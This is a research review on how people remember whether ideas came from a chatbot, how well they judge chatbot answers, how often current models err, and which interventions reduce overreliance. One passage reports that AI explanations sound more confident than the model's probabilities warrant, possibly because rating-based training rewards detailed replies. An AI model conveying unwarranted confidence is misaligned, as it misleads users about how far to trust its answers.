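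People's answers about whose idea it was seem to have depended about as much on who wrote the sentence as on who actually had the idea. When people had written the sentence themselves, they credited themselves with the idea about 92% of the time if it was theirs and 62% of the time if it was the chatbot's. When the chatbot had written the sentence, the figures were 64% and 21%. Who had the idea therefore shifted the answers by 30 to 43 percentage points, and who wrote the sentence shifted them by 28 to 42.

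This may explain why accuracy partly recovered, to 79%, when the chatbot did both steps. Anyone who assumed that the idea came from whoever wrote the sentence would be right about both. Zindulka and colleagues recommend keeping to a consistent way of working, saying that it supports memory. It may, but people with equally poor memories could get the same scores if their shortcut happened to give the right answer.

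When asked how they had decided what came from the AI, 58% of participants mentioned features of the writing, such as tone, length or British spelling. Zindulka and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because people in other studies could tell AI text from human text only 50% to 55% of the time. But those people were mostly judging strangers' writing, and people know their own style much better. Using a model that separates remembering from guessing, the team also estimated that participants who recognised a sentence remembered the source of its wording 62% of the time and the source of its idea only 39% of the time. When participants had forgotten the source, they tended to credit themselves with the idea and the AI with the wording.

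People had little sense of how often they were wrong. When they wrote up a chatbot's idea, their accuracy about whose idea it was was 55 points lower than when they did everything alone, but their confidence was only 5 points lower. With the chatbot's ideas, they were also no surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, so their confidence couldn't help them decide which ideas to check.

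At the end, people estimated what share they had got right. On average, their estimates were 12% higher than their actual accuracy for ideas and 6% higher for sentences. These are relative differences, so at that rate someone who got 70% right would guess about 78% for ideas and 74% for sentences. This modest overconfidence is uncertain, because the actual scores included unfamiliar sentences that people had correctly rejected, while the question asked only about the sources they had named.

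In the experiment, people working with the chatbot could only paste in its text and delete parts of it, whereas most users would also rewrite it. They also had no chat history to consult, although many chatbots keep one. Zindulka says in the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026) that universities can't realistically expect students to report their AI use from memory, and that documenting the work from the start is more effective. The results support him, at least for students who develop a chatbot's ideas in their own words.

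### Which website was it?

People in Zindulka's experiment had worked on the material. People who read facts online do less with them, and Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, tested whether these readers notice if a fact came from an AI. They told 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz and gave them short descriptions of six websites. In a pilot study, the researchers had chosen six sites, assuming that readers would see three as AI-written and three as human-written. Nothing on the screen labelled the sites as either. Participants then read 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the sites. After a filler task, they took a surprise test. They saw the statements again with 42 new ones and said which site each had come from, or that it was new.

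The test can detect a partial memory. Suppose someone saw "Volleyball was invented in Massachusetts" on ChatGPT but remembers only that it came from an AI. She will guess among the AI sites, so her wrong answers will tend to be Gemini rather than Wikipedia. If she has forgotten the source entirely, about two in five of her wrong answers will still be AI sites by chance, because two of the five wrong options are. Metzger and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how often people remembered the type of site when they had forgotten the site itself.

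People remembered whether a statement came from an AI or a human site with an estimated probability of 0.00 for AI sites and 0.12 for human ones. They had paid attention to the statements, since they detected old and new ones with a probability of 0.79. But they also hardly ever remembered the particular website (0.01 for AI sites and 0.05 for human ones), so they may have ignored sources altogether. If so, the study leaves open whether they care about the difference between AI and human authors. Metzger and colleagues plan a follow-up that makes the sources more noticeable.

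### Web pages and chat answers as cues

If people infer a source from the details they remember, web pages should give them more clues than a chatbot does. A baking blog has a name, a logo and perhaps a photograph of its author, and it looks different from a food-science page reached through another link. A chatbot's answers about bread and tax appear in the same window and typeface, and in much the same tone. Experiments in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* found that perceptual similarity between sources affects how readily people mistake other people's answers for their own.

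People use these cues while they search. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) observed people using web search and a chat system. Searchers chose articles by their domain or origin, and seven participants considered how old the information was. The researchers could record judgements about a source's trustworthiness only for web search, because the chat answers did not give their sources. One participant said the missing sources bothered him a little.

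People may notice a site's name while choosing a link and still forget it within a week, and Metzger's participants remembered almost nothing about the sites. But they saw simplified screenshots of sites they had not chosen, compared or clicked through to. Ward found that Google users claimed online answers as their own more often than Wikipedia users did, which is better evidence that a page's surroundings help people remember that an answer came from elsewhere.

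The framework also gives a reason to expect the opposite. A searcher who reconciles two conflicting pages has done mental work, and she may later take her memory of that work as a sign that she knew the answer or reasoned it out. Someone who pastes a question into a chatbot has done almost none, so she may be better at recognizing that a fact did not come from her, though she may be worse at remembering which conversation it came from. She could lose that advantage if she then develops the answer in her own words, as Zindulka's participants did with the chatbot's ideas.

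No published experiment appears to have compared how well people remember where information came from after using a chatbot and after searching the web. Marois and colleagues gave chatbot users and web searchers a surprise memory test, but only on the content of the answers. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that AI-mediated search may make it harder to remember having looked something up, because it removes the step-by-step browsing that leaves distinctive memories. They present this as a hypothesis, and their own experiment did not test it because it had no search group.

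### What a direct test would need

The chatbot and the search engine would have to supply the same facts in nearly the same words. Otherwise, a difference in memory might come from the content rather than the tool. One of the learning experiments already used a custom search engine, and researchers could fill a similar one with pages that contain the chatbot's sentences among other material.

Participants would also need to answer some questions unaided, so that "this was mine" is sometimes correct. Researchers would have to account for what participants already knew, because a person who already knew why bread goes stale is right to call the answer her own, even if she also looked it up. Testing this just before the task would show participants the gaps in their knowledge, and that alone can change how they judge themselves. Researchers could test them several weeks earlier, or use facts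 so obscure that almost nobody knows them.

The test should come as a surprise, at least a week later, and use plain wording. Symeonidou and Kuhlmann (2021) explain in *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory* that test items usually appear in a form that doesn't reveal their source. Zindulka's participants saw their sentences as written, so tone and spelling could have revealed the source. However, people may not recognise reworded items at all.

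A study comparing chatbot users with searchers would have to ask both groups the same question, such as whether each item was their own idea, came from the tool, or is new. "Which website?" wouldn't work for chatbot users, though searchers could also name the site afterwards. The analysis should separate memory from guessing, as Metzger's did, because a group that answers "the tool" whenever it is unsure will score well on the tool's facts and badly on its own ideas. The study would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

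A third group could use a chatbot whose answers have a different name, colour and layout for each subject. If searchers remember sources better only because web pages look distinct, this group should remember them about as well. If it does no better than the ordinary chatbot group, the work of searching is the more likely cause.

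## How well do users judge whether an AI answer is right?

Remembering that a fact came from a chatbot helps people only if they know how far to trust the chatbot. Checking every reply takes time, so in practice they have to judge from the reply itself which ones look doubtful. Two of the larger studies of how well people do this gave one group a search engine, so they also show whether people are better at catching errors on the web.

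### The model's confidence and the user's

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, so researchers can measure how strongly it favoured the one it gave. Users don't normally see this measurement. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can tell from a reply's wording how likely it is to be right.

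The researchers had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answer exam-style multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answer trivia questions. For multiple choice, they measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Then 122 people each read 40 of the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The table shows how sensitive the models' probabilities and people's estimates were to whether an answer was right, where 0.5 is chance.

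| | Model's own probability | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, although the model's probabilities separated them fairly well. People also overestimated the answers' accuracy. With GPT-3.5, their confidence was off by about 29 percentage points on average, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than others.

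In a further experiment, 179 people saw explanations of different lengths that opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Their confidence fell as the wording became less certain. They were also more confident in long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than in short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident when they saw only the answer and the phrase. But the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). People seem to have treated length as a sign of quality.

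Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound more confident than the probabilities warrant. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and people prefer detailed replies. A model also writes its explanation after choosing an answer, so the explanation tends to support it. The researchers did not test either idea.

One reanalysis tested whether more honest wording would help. It used only the ratings in which the chatbot's phrase happened to match the model's probability, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. In those ratings, people were better calibrated and more sensitive. The benefit could be larger in practice, because the participants had seen phrases that often did not match, and people whose chatbot's phrases always matched might learn to rely on them more.

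Better judgement did not lead to better answers, however. On the multiple-choice questions, people answered after seeing the AI's answer, and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right 39% of the time. They knew little about the subjects and could not look anything up, so they had little means of finding a better answer when they doubted the AI's.

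### Choosing a car

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to imagine running a delivery service and to choose between two SUVs, five times. The correct choice was always the SUV with more cargo space relative to its length. To look up information, some people used a search engine that returned links, while others used an AI tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in its own text but could not hold a conversation.

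The researchers had found that the tool often gave the wrong cargo space for one vehicle, the Toyota 4Runner, because it reported the figure with the rear seats up instead of down. They put this vehicle in the last pair, after four easy pairs.

| | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the four easy pairs | 92% | 95% |
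| Correct on the pair with the 4Runner | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The AI tool halved the time people took to choose a vehicle, and it did no harm when its answers were right. Whether people chose correctly depended entirely on what the tool told them. Of the 51 people in the AI group, 27 received a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle. None of them asked again about the wrong figure, even though it showed one of the roomiest vehicles with the smallest cargo space.

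The other 24 mostly got a right answer because they had asked differently. Among people who sent a single query, most of those who were misled had pasted in the researchers' question word for word, while those who got a right answer tended to have rephrased it. Everyone who sent four or more queries chose correctly. Breaking a question into parts may therefore protect people from some errors even if they never notice one.

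Afterwards, the two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally, so people who had been misled apparently didn't know it. However, the rating covered all five choices, and four of those had gone well.

In the second experiment, 120 people used a similar AI tool built on the older GPT-3, which let the researchers see the model's probabilities. One group saw plain text. For another, the tool marked a measurement in red if its probability was 50% or lower, and in green if it was higher. A third group saw only the red marks. On the pair where the tool was wrong, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red.

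The coloured marks worked by making people ask again. Among people who first asked for the whole comparison, those shown plain text rarely asked again (2 of 19), whether the answer was right or wrong. Those shown colours asked again in 5 of 24 cases when the answer was right and 15 of 31 when it was wrong.

These conditions favoured highlighting. The researchers made sure the tool's mistake had a low probability, so the red marks appeared in the right place. They also gave the tool the correct measurements for every query except the first one about that pair, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figure. Even with these advantages, more than 40% of the people who saw colours chose the wrong vehicle. A chatbot in ordinary use might assign a high probability to a wrong figure, or repeat it when asked again.

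### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Most people do not see probabilities or coloured marks, so they have to rely on the reply itself. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people submitted the wrong answer in 9 of them. Their confidence in those nine cases averaged 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the average of 5.97 when they accepted a right answer.

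The researchers then had people try again and suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. People submitted the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some said they were more confident because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times, but repetition from a single source is weak evidence that an answer is right.

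In the main experiment, 308 people answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI called "Theta". The researchers had prepared Theta's replies with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, and half of its answers were wrong. Some replies contained only an answer, and others added an explanation, three clickable sources or both.

| What the reply contained | People who were right when the AI was right | People who were right when the AI was wrong |
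|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 22% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 32% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, but about two-thirds of people still accepted a wrong answer that came with sources. The answers were unusually hard to judge because the study used questions that fewer than half of people got right without help. The wrong answer was often the one people would have guessed anyway.

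The best kind of reply depends on how often the AI is wrong. When half the answers were wrong, as in the experiment, people did best with sources and no explanation, averaging about 53% correct. If only 1 answer in 20 were wrong and people reacted the same way, they would get about 77% right with sources and an explanation, 75% with an explanation alone and 71% with sources alone. Explanations do better than sources once fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. So a feature that makes errors harder to catch can still help people on average, if it also persuades them to accept right answers they would otherwise have rejected.

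Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People were right 17% of the time when the explanation had no contradiction and 30% when it did, so 70% still agreed with the wrong answer despite the contradiction. The researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, and the questions where they appeared may have been easier for other reasons.

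Sources can help people catch errors only if people open them. In this experiment, 189 of the 308 people never clicked a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw the links and didn't click. People who click may be more careful in general, so clicking may not explain the whole difference. Few of the ChatGPT users in Mittal's diary study described checking the chatbot's answers.

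### Watching people check

Click counts leave out people who look at a source's name without clicking on it. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* (2026) used an eye tracker to record where 96 students looked while they worked. They had 20 minutes to solve a problem about an online shop's after-sales rules, using ChatGPT (GPT-5.3), Bing search without AI summaries, or both. They then had 10 minutes to solve a similar problem with the same tools. The researchers counted as source evidence anything that showed where a claim came from, such as a link, a publisher's name or a date.

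| | ChatGPT | Web search | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time spent on source evidence | 12% | 23% | 28% |
| Return looks at sources | 3.2 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Tried to check a claim against another source | 25% | 69% | 78% |
| Revised their answer | 31% | 59% | 78% |
| Copied AI text directly | 44% | 0% | 13% |
| Trust in the tool for the task (1 to 5) | 4.18 | 3.42 | 3.74 |
| Time for both problems | 24.2 minutes | 29.1 minutes | 26.8 minutes |
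| Score on the second problem | 77 | 82 | 87 |

Students who used only ChatGPT trusted their tool most, checked least, and scored lowest on the second problem. Across all students, those with higher trust tended to check less (a correlation of −0.38), but trust had no clear relationship with score. Students who had both tools took less than three minutes longer than the ChatGPT group and scored about ten points higher.

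The ChatGPT group could not open other websites, which partly explains its low rate of checking. The researchers counted students as trying to check a claim if they asked ChatGPT for a second source for it. That is a much weaker test than comparing two independent web pages, so the real gap in checking may be larger than the measured one (25% against 69%). But the web group had more sources to look at, which would raise its viewing time whatever the students thought of them.

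The researchers also told everyone to check relevant claims, and people probably check less when nobody asks them to. Looking at a source does not show that someone understood it. The study did not measure how often ChatGPT's answers were wrong, so it can show that students trusted ChatGPT more but not whether they trusted it too much.

### How often are current chatbots wrong?

Whether people trust chatbots too much depends on how good the chatbots are, and most of these experiments used models that are now old. Participants also saw far more errors than a typical user would, mostly because the researchers wanted enough errors to study.

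| Study | AI model | Wrong answers that participants could meet |
|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, GPT-4o mini | 37% to 50%, on questions chosen to vary in difficulty |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-3 | One pair per person, chosen because the tool tended to get it wrong |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o, from 2024 | 50%, by design |
| *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* | GPT-5.3 | Not measured |

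In an early comparison, people who fact-checked a news story scored 5.83 with ChatGPT and 8.37 with Google, according to The Decoder's *Study compares ChatGPT's and Google's search performance and user experience*. The researchers judged that 70.8% of the ChatGPT group relied on it too much. The sample was very small, and ChatGPT's verdict changed with the wording of the question.

Newer models make fewer mistakes, and web access makes a large difference. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions on widely known facts and 200 on news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which was probably too recent to be in any of the models' training data. Each question included the option "Not enough information to answer". Without searching, each of the five models answered at least 98% of the questions on widely known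 facts correctly.

GPT-5 mini and xAI's Grok 4 Fast made the best use of search on the news questions. The shares of wrong answers below are approximate and are calculated from the published figures.

| News questions | Right | Declined to answer | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini without search | 37% | 49% | 14% | 28% |
| GPT-5 mini with search | 83% | 14% | 3% | 3% |
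| Grok 4 Fast without search | 24% | 70% | 7% | 22% |
| Grok 4 Fast with search | 83% | 16% | 1% | 1% |

When asked about recent news, a chatbot may be wrong roughly a quarter of the time if it answers from memory, but only occasionally if it searches. But models with a search tool don't always use it. Mistral Small searched for only 39 of 191 news questions, and answered 38 of those 39 correctly. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast were also less reliable when a question had no time cue, such as a year or the word "recent". Adding the date to a question may improve the answer, though the researchers did not test that directly.

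In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots answered multiple-choice questions about fresh news over 14 days, and 88.1% of their 12,600 answers were right. Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 4.5% of its questions wrong, and GPT-5 got 14% wrong. The best systems got roughly 60% right on a similar test in 2022. People usually ask open questions, which are harder because they give the model no options to rule out.

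As of November 2026, Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate on a test by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, at 4.2% (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*). A hallucination here is a made-up or false answer. A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, so this rate doesn't mean that Gemini 4 Carbon got 96% of the questions right. The comparison included models that got as few as 45% right.

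An average also doesn't show where the errors are. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that many answers were reliable and that none repeated the main misinformation on the most sensitive civic topics. But some gave outdated figures as current, and some described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Such errors are hard to notice because the answer is correct for some people or used to be correct. One chatbot also gave inconsistent answers to the same question over time, which a user who asked only once could not have noticed.

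### When is checking worth it?

Checking a reply is worthwhile when

chance the reply is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot when her bus leaves, and a wrong answer would make her wait an extra 10 minutes. Checking the bus company's timetable takes half a minute and would catch only 80% of errors, because she sometimes reads the wrong column. If 20% of such answers are wrong, checking saves her 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.6 minutes on average, well over the half minute it takes. If 3% are wrong, it saves 0.03 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.24 minutes, so she does better to trust the chatbot and occasionally wait.

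The break-even error rate is 6.25%. For both GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, this falls between the error rates with and without search, so whether the chatbot has searched the web may matter more to her than which of the two she uses.

The result also depends on how much time an error wastes. If 3% of replies are wrong, checking saves time on average when an error would waste more than about 21 minutes. If she asks about the last bus and a wrong answer would mean an hour's walk home, checking the timetable saves her 1.44 minutes on average, so she should check it.

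In some work, errors are so expensive that checking is worthwhile even if they are rare. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. One court ordered attorneys to pay more than $110,000 for a submission with 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. If looking up a citation takes $10 of a lawyer's time and catches 80% of fabrications, checking would be worth the cost even if only one unchecked citation in 8,800 led to such a penalty.

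Assuming that a check reveals 80% of errors may be optimistic. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who opened the sources were right only 37% of the time when the AI was wrong, and some of them would have been right without the sources. If the woman's check revealed 37% of errors, it would be worth doing only when more than about 13.5% of replies were wrong. Reading a timetable is easier than judging a trivia question from three web pages, so the share of errors she catches depends heavily on what she is checking.

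Someone who doesn't check answers when 3% of them are wrong may therefore be making a sensible choice. Researchers often call it overreliance when a person accepts a wrong answer, but a person following a good policy can still accept one sometimes. To establish that people rely too much on AI, a study has to show that they check less than is worthwhile, which requires a realistic error rate and consequences for errors. None of the experiments above had both.

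### Why rare errors are hard to notice

Suppose a user is 95% sure of every reply she gets. If 70% of the replies are right, she is overconfident by 25 percentage points. If the company releases a better model and 97% are right, her confidence is only 2 points too low. She now looks well calibrated, although her judgment hasn't improved. She is still equally sure of right and wrong replies, so her sensitivity remains 0.5.

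A user who accepts every reply is better off with a new model that gets 3 in 100 wrong than with an old one that got 30 wrong. This is true even if she used to catch half of the old model's errors, because she still accepted the other 15. Rare errors are a problem mainly on questions where a mistake has serious consequences, since she has no warning that a particular reply is wrong.

Experience does little to help her. If she checks one reply in ten and every check is reliable, she will find an error about once in 33 replies with the old model and about once in 333 with the new one. Each check that confirms a reply gives her a reason to check less. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* similarly argues that a system with 95% accuracy encourages reliance in a way that one with 70% accuracy does not. The people choosing cars had seen four good answers before the bad one.

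When errors are rare, it makes sense to check only the most doubtful replies, so sensitivity, or how well a user's confidence separates right replies from wrong ones, matters more. Suppose 3 of 100 replies are wrong and a user checks the 10 she trusts least. The table shows how many errors she could expect to find, if her confidence in right and wrong replies follows bell curves of equal width.

| Sensitivity | Errors among the 10 least trusted replies | Error rate among them | Above the 6.25% needed for checking to pay? |
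|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (chance) | 0.3 | 3% | No |
| 0.60 (people, in the study by Steyvers and colleagues) | 0.5 | 5% | No |
| 0.78 (GPT-4o mini's own probabilities on trivia) | 1.2 | 12% | Yes |

If she told right answers from wrong ones as well as people did in that study, even the replies she doubted most would not be worth half a minute each to check. If she could see the model's own probabilities, and they were as informative as GPT-4o mini's were on trivia, checking the ten least certain replies would be worth the time, though she would still miss more than half of the errors.

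The 0.60 figure comes from older models and hard questions, and newer models' errors could be easier or harder to spot. Measuring this at today's error rates would take hundreds of people to collect as many errors as a few dozen saw in the older experiments, because at a 3% error rate, someone who judges 40 replies sees about one wrong answer. Researchers could save money by adding errors, but participants who see many errors may become more suspicious than ordinary users.

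## What reduces overconfidence after using AI?

People who can't tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones are unlikely to learn the difference just by using it more, so researchers have tried changing how people use it. Some interventions have people attempt or explain the material themselves. Others show people how much of the work they are handing over to the chatbot, or keep a record of it.

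Few of the experiments compared people's self-assessments with their actual performance. Most measured only whether people learned more or produced better work. Learning more can also reduce overconfidence, because someone who expects to score 90% but scores 60% would be right if she learned enough to score 90%.

### Trying first and explaining afterwards

The simplest measure is to try to answer before looking anything up. In Ward's experiments with Google, people who wrote down their own answers first rated their memories lower, and a 25-second wait for results also removed the inflated ratings. Chatbot research has looked more at how well people work when they start alone. Kewenig and colleagues describe a study by Jiayin Zhi, Harsh Kumar and Mina Lee in which people who began a task without a language model thought more critically and remembered more of the material, provided they had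 enough time. People's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between conditions, so trying first may improve their work without changing their opinion of it.

Eleftheriou and colleagues tested explaining afterwards, along with two other measures, in a web application called Deep3. They randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students at European universities, to an ordinary chatbot or one of three alternatives:

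- Future-self explanations: the chatbot answered, asked the person to explain the answer in her own words, corrected her explanation and decided whether to ask again.
- Contrasting cases: the chatbot presented counterarguments and common misconceptions and asked questions about them, which people could skip.
- Guided hints: the chatbot led the person through one step at a time and offered the full solution only after she had made an attempt.

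Each person used the chatbot to understand an academic concept and to solve a logic puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, and a researcher marked their answers.

People who used the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 but scored only 1.90 out of 3, the lowest score of the four groups. Those who had to explain the answer rated their understanding at 4.32 and scored 2.36. With both measures converted to a 0 to 100 scale, the ordinary group's rating was 28 points above its score, and the explaining group's was 4 points above. About two-thirds of the reduction in that gap came from higher scores, and the rest from lower ratings.

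People who rate their understanding highly aren't predicting a particular mark, so the two gaps are useful only for comparing the groups. The gaps also come from group averages, so they can't show whether individuals judged themselves more accurately. With about 21 people in each group, the difference in concept scores could be due to chance. The only clear improvement in scores was on the puzzle, where guided hints raised them by 1.14 standard deviations over the ordinary chatbot, whose users averaged 1.40 out of 4.

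The three alternatives also gave shorter replies and offered summaries and quizzes, which the ordinary chatbot did not, so these features may explain part of the benefit. Overall workload, trust and satisfaction did not differ clearly between the groups. The effect on time is unclear. The paper reports that the explaining group finished the concept task faster than the ordinary group, but the published statistic has the same sign as those for more prompts and higher scores, which suggests that the explaining group was slower.

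People could also skip some of the extra work. They saw about 2.5 contrasting questions per task and answered fewer than one on average, and some in the explaining group didn't realise that they were the ones being asked to explain.

### Deciding how much to hand over

The alternatives in Deep3 changed what the chatbot did. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would ask a chatbot for less help if they could see what they were handing over. In August 2026, 704 people in the UK practised ten problems in fraction arithmetic and then took a six-question test without help. One group practised alone. Four groups had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only if asked.

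After each problem, two of those four groups received metacognitive feedback, a short note that a language model wrote based on their chat. The note described how the participant had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice on the next problem. If a participant had asked for the whole solution, the note might point out that they had practised reading a solution instead of working one out. It did not tell participants to ask for less help.

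The researchers also tested a reward for asking for less help. In two of the groups, including one that received notes, people earned 10 points for a right answer if they had used no help or only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

| Practice condition | Asked for the full answer | Score during practice | Score on the test without help |
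|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | n/a | 68% | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| Assistant and notes | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| Assistant, notes and points | 10% | 78% | 64% |

On average, the notes reduced the share of problems on which people asked for the full answer by about 5 percentage points, or half a problem out of nine. They raised test scores by about 5 points, or a third of a question out of six. The researchers had planned one-sided tests, which gave p-values of 0.026 and 0.030. Two-sided tests would give about 0.05 and 0.06, so the evidence is promising but not strong.

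The notes seem to have interrupted a habit of asking for full answers. About as many people asked for at least one full answer with notes (38%) as with the assistant alone (39%). But after asking for one, people asked for the next in 56% of cases with notes and 70% without. Storm and his colleagues had found a similar habit with Google.

The notes did not make people better at judging themselves. Everyone predicted their test score beforehand, and all five groups underestimated it by an average of 0.5 to 0.9 questions out of six, so there was no average overconfidence to correct. The groups also didn't differ clearly in metacognitive sensitivity. The notes appear to have changed people's decisions about asking for help without changing their view of their own ability.

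The group that had only the notes and the assistant also scored about the same as people who had practised alone. Maier and colleagues found no clear harm from using the assistant that the notes could have undone, since the gap between 65% and 62% could easily be due to chance.

The points did not clearly improve either outcome. They made people use the assistant less often, but people given only points still asked for the full answer on 63% of the problems where they used it, compared with 51% for people given only notes. The points-only group also found the work harder than the notes-only group did. Tying points to help gives people a reason to avoid the assistant altogether, including the explanations that might teach them something.

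A stricter measure is to have the chatbot withhold full answers. Maier and colleagues describe a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and others in which high-school students practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT. They did better during practice but worse on a later exam without it, and they did not recognise the decline. A version that gave hints instead of answers prevented this decline. But other research found that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them rely on the system more. Students may also switch to an unrestricted chatbot if one is available.

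### Planning before the AI writes

At work, people often care more about the finished document than the practice they get from writing it. Kewenig and colleagues tested whether requiring people to plan first helps them produce better documents and remember more about them. They randomly assigned 297 people in the United States to write a professional brief with GPT-5.3 in either an ordinary chat window or one that added planning steps.

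In the planning version, participants typed a request, then filled in a panel about their message, reader and desired outcome. The software used the request and these choices to generate a second panel of possible approaches, structures and points to consider. The AI then drafted the brief. Everyone wrote a second brief in the ordinary window so the researchers could see whether the benefit remained without the panels. One brief was about a four-day week for city employees and the other about a client's move to hybrid work.

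| | First brief, planning panels | First brief, ordinary chat | Second brief, had used panels | Second brief, had not used panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.71 | 3.96 | 4.08 | 3.93 |
| Recalled a topic three days later | 65% | 46% | 54% | 38% |

The panels raised the first brief's score by about 0.3 standard deviations and the second's by about 0.2 when a language model graded the text without its formatting. Human raters who read 107 of the briefs also preferred those by people who had used the panels, by a wider margin. Using the panels added about 11 minutes to the first brief. The second took no extra time and was still slightly better, so the added time would be worthwhile if the benefit continued.

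The recall result is less certain. The researchers asked only what each brief had been about and accepted either topic for either brief. About half of the participants didn't return for the follow-up, and the estimates are very imprecise. Even so, fewer than half of the people who had used only the ordinary chat could name a topic they had written about three days earlier.

The trial did not measure overconfidence, because nobody compared people's opinions of their briefs with the briefs' quality. It did show that people can misjudge the tool. Those who used the panels wrote better briefs, but they rated the AI about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. People might turn the panels off for that reason if they could. In the second task, 40% of all participants, and 37% of those who had used the panels, used the researchers' task wording nearly verbatim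 as a prompt.

### Recording what the AI contributed

Planning may help people remember what they wrote about, but they may still forget whose ideas they used. In the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people who wrote up a chatbot's idea correctly named the idea's source only 38% of the time a week later. The researchers recommend that people log AI contributions as they use them. Writers could save their prompts with their drafts, and teachers could ask for the log along with the essay.

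The researchers did not test logging. A log would give people something to check, but it would not improve their memories. It would help only if they opened it, and people who feel sure of a wrong memory have little reason to.

Several tools already record AI use in writing, including HaLLMark, DraftMarks and Grammarly Authorship. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) notes that many of them work only in their own editors, so writers have to give up the software they prefer. Tracing a contribution can also require going back through old versions of the text. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) proposes permanent marks on AI-written passages and a meter that shows the AI's share of a draft.

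A meter like that would miss the cases that people remember worst. If a student took her central argument from a chatbot but typed every sentence herself, the meter would show almost no AI text. A useful log therefore has to include the conversation as well as the finished text.

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, a system for analysing people's conversations with chatbots. It uses language models to break a project into specific requirements, such as including a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan, and to trace who introduced each one and what prompted it. In 638 real conversations, chatbots made 11% to 26% of the contributions that shaped people's goals. They contributed more to the details than to the overall direction.

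When ten people saw this analysis of their own conversations, their ratings of who had contributed what moved by nearly 2 points on a five-point scale. That is a large change, but the sample is very small. The change shows that the analysis influenced them, but it doesn't show that their new ratings were correct. In hand checks, the system's output was more than 90% accurate, which gives some reason to think the ratings improved.

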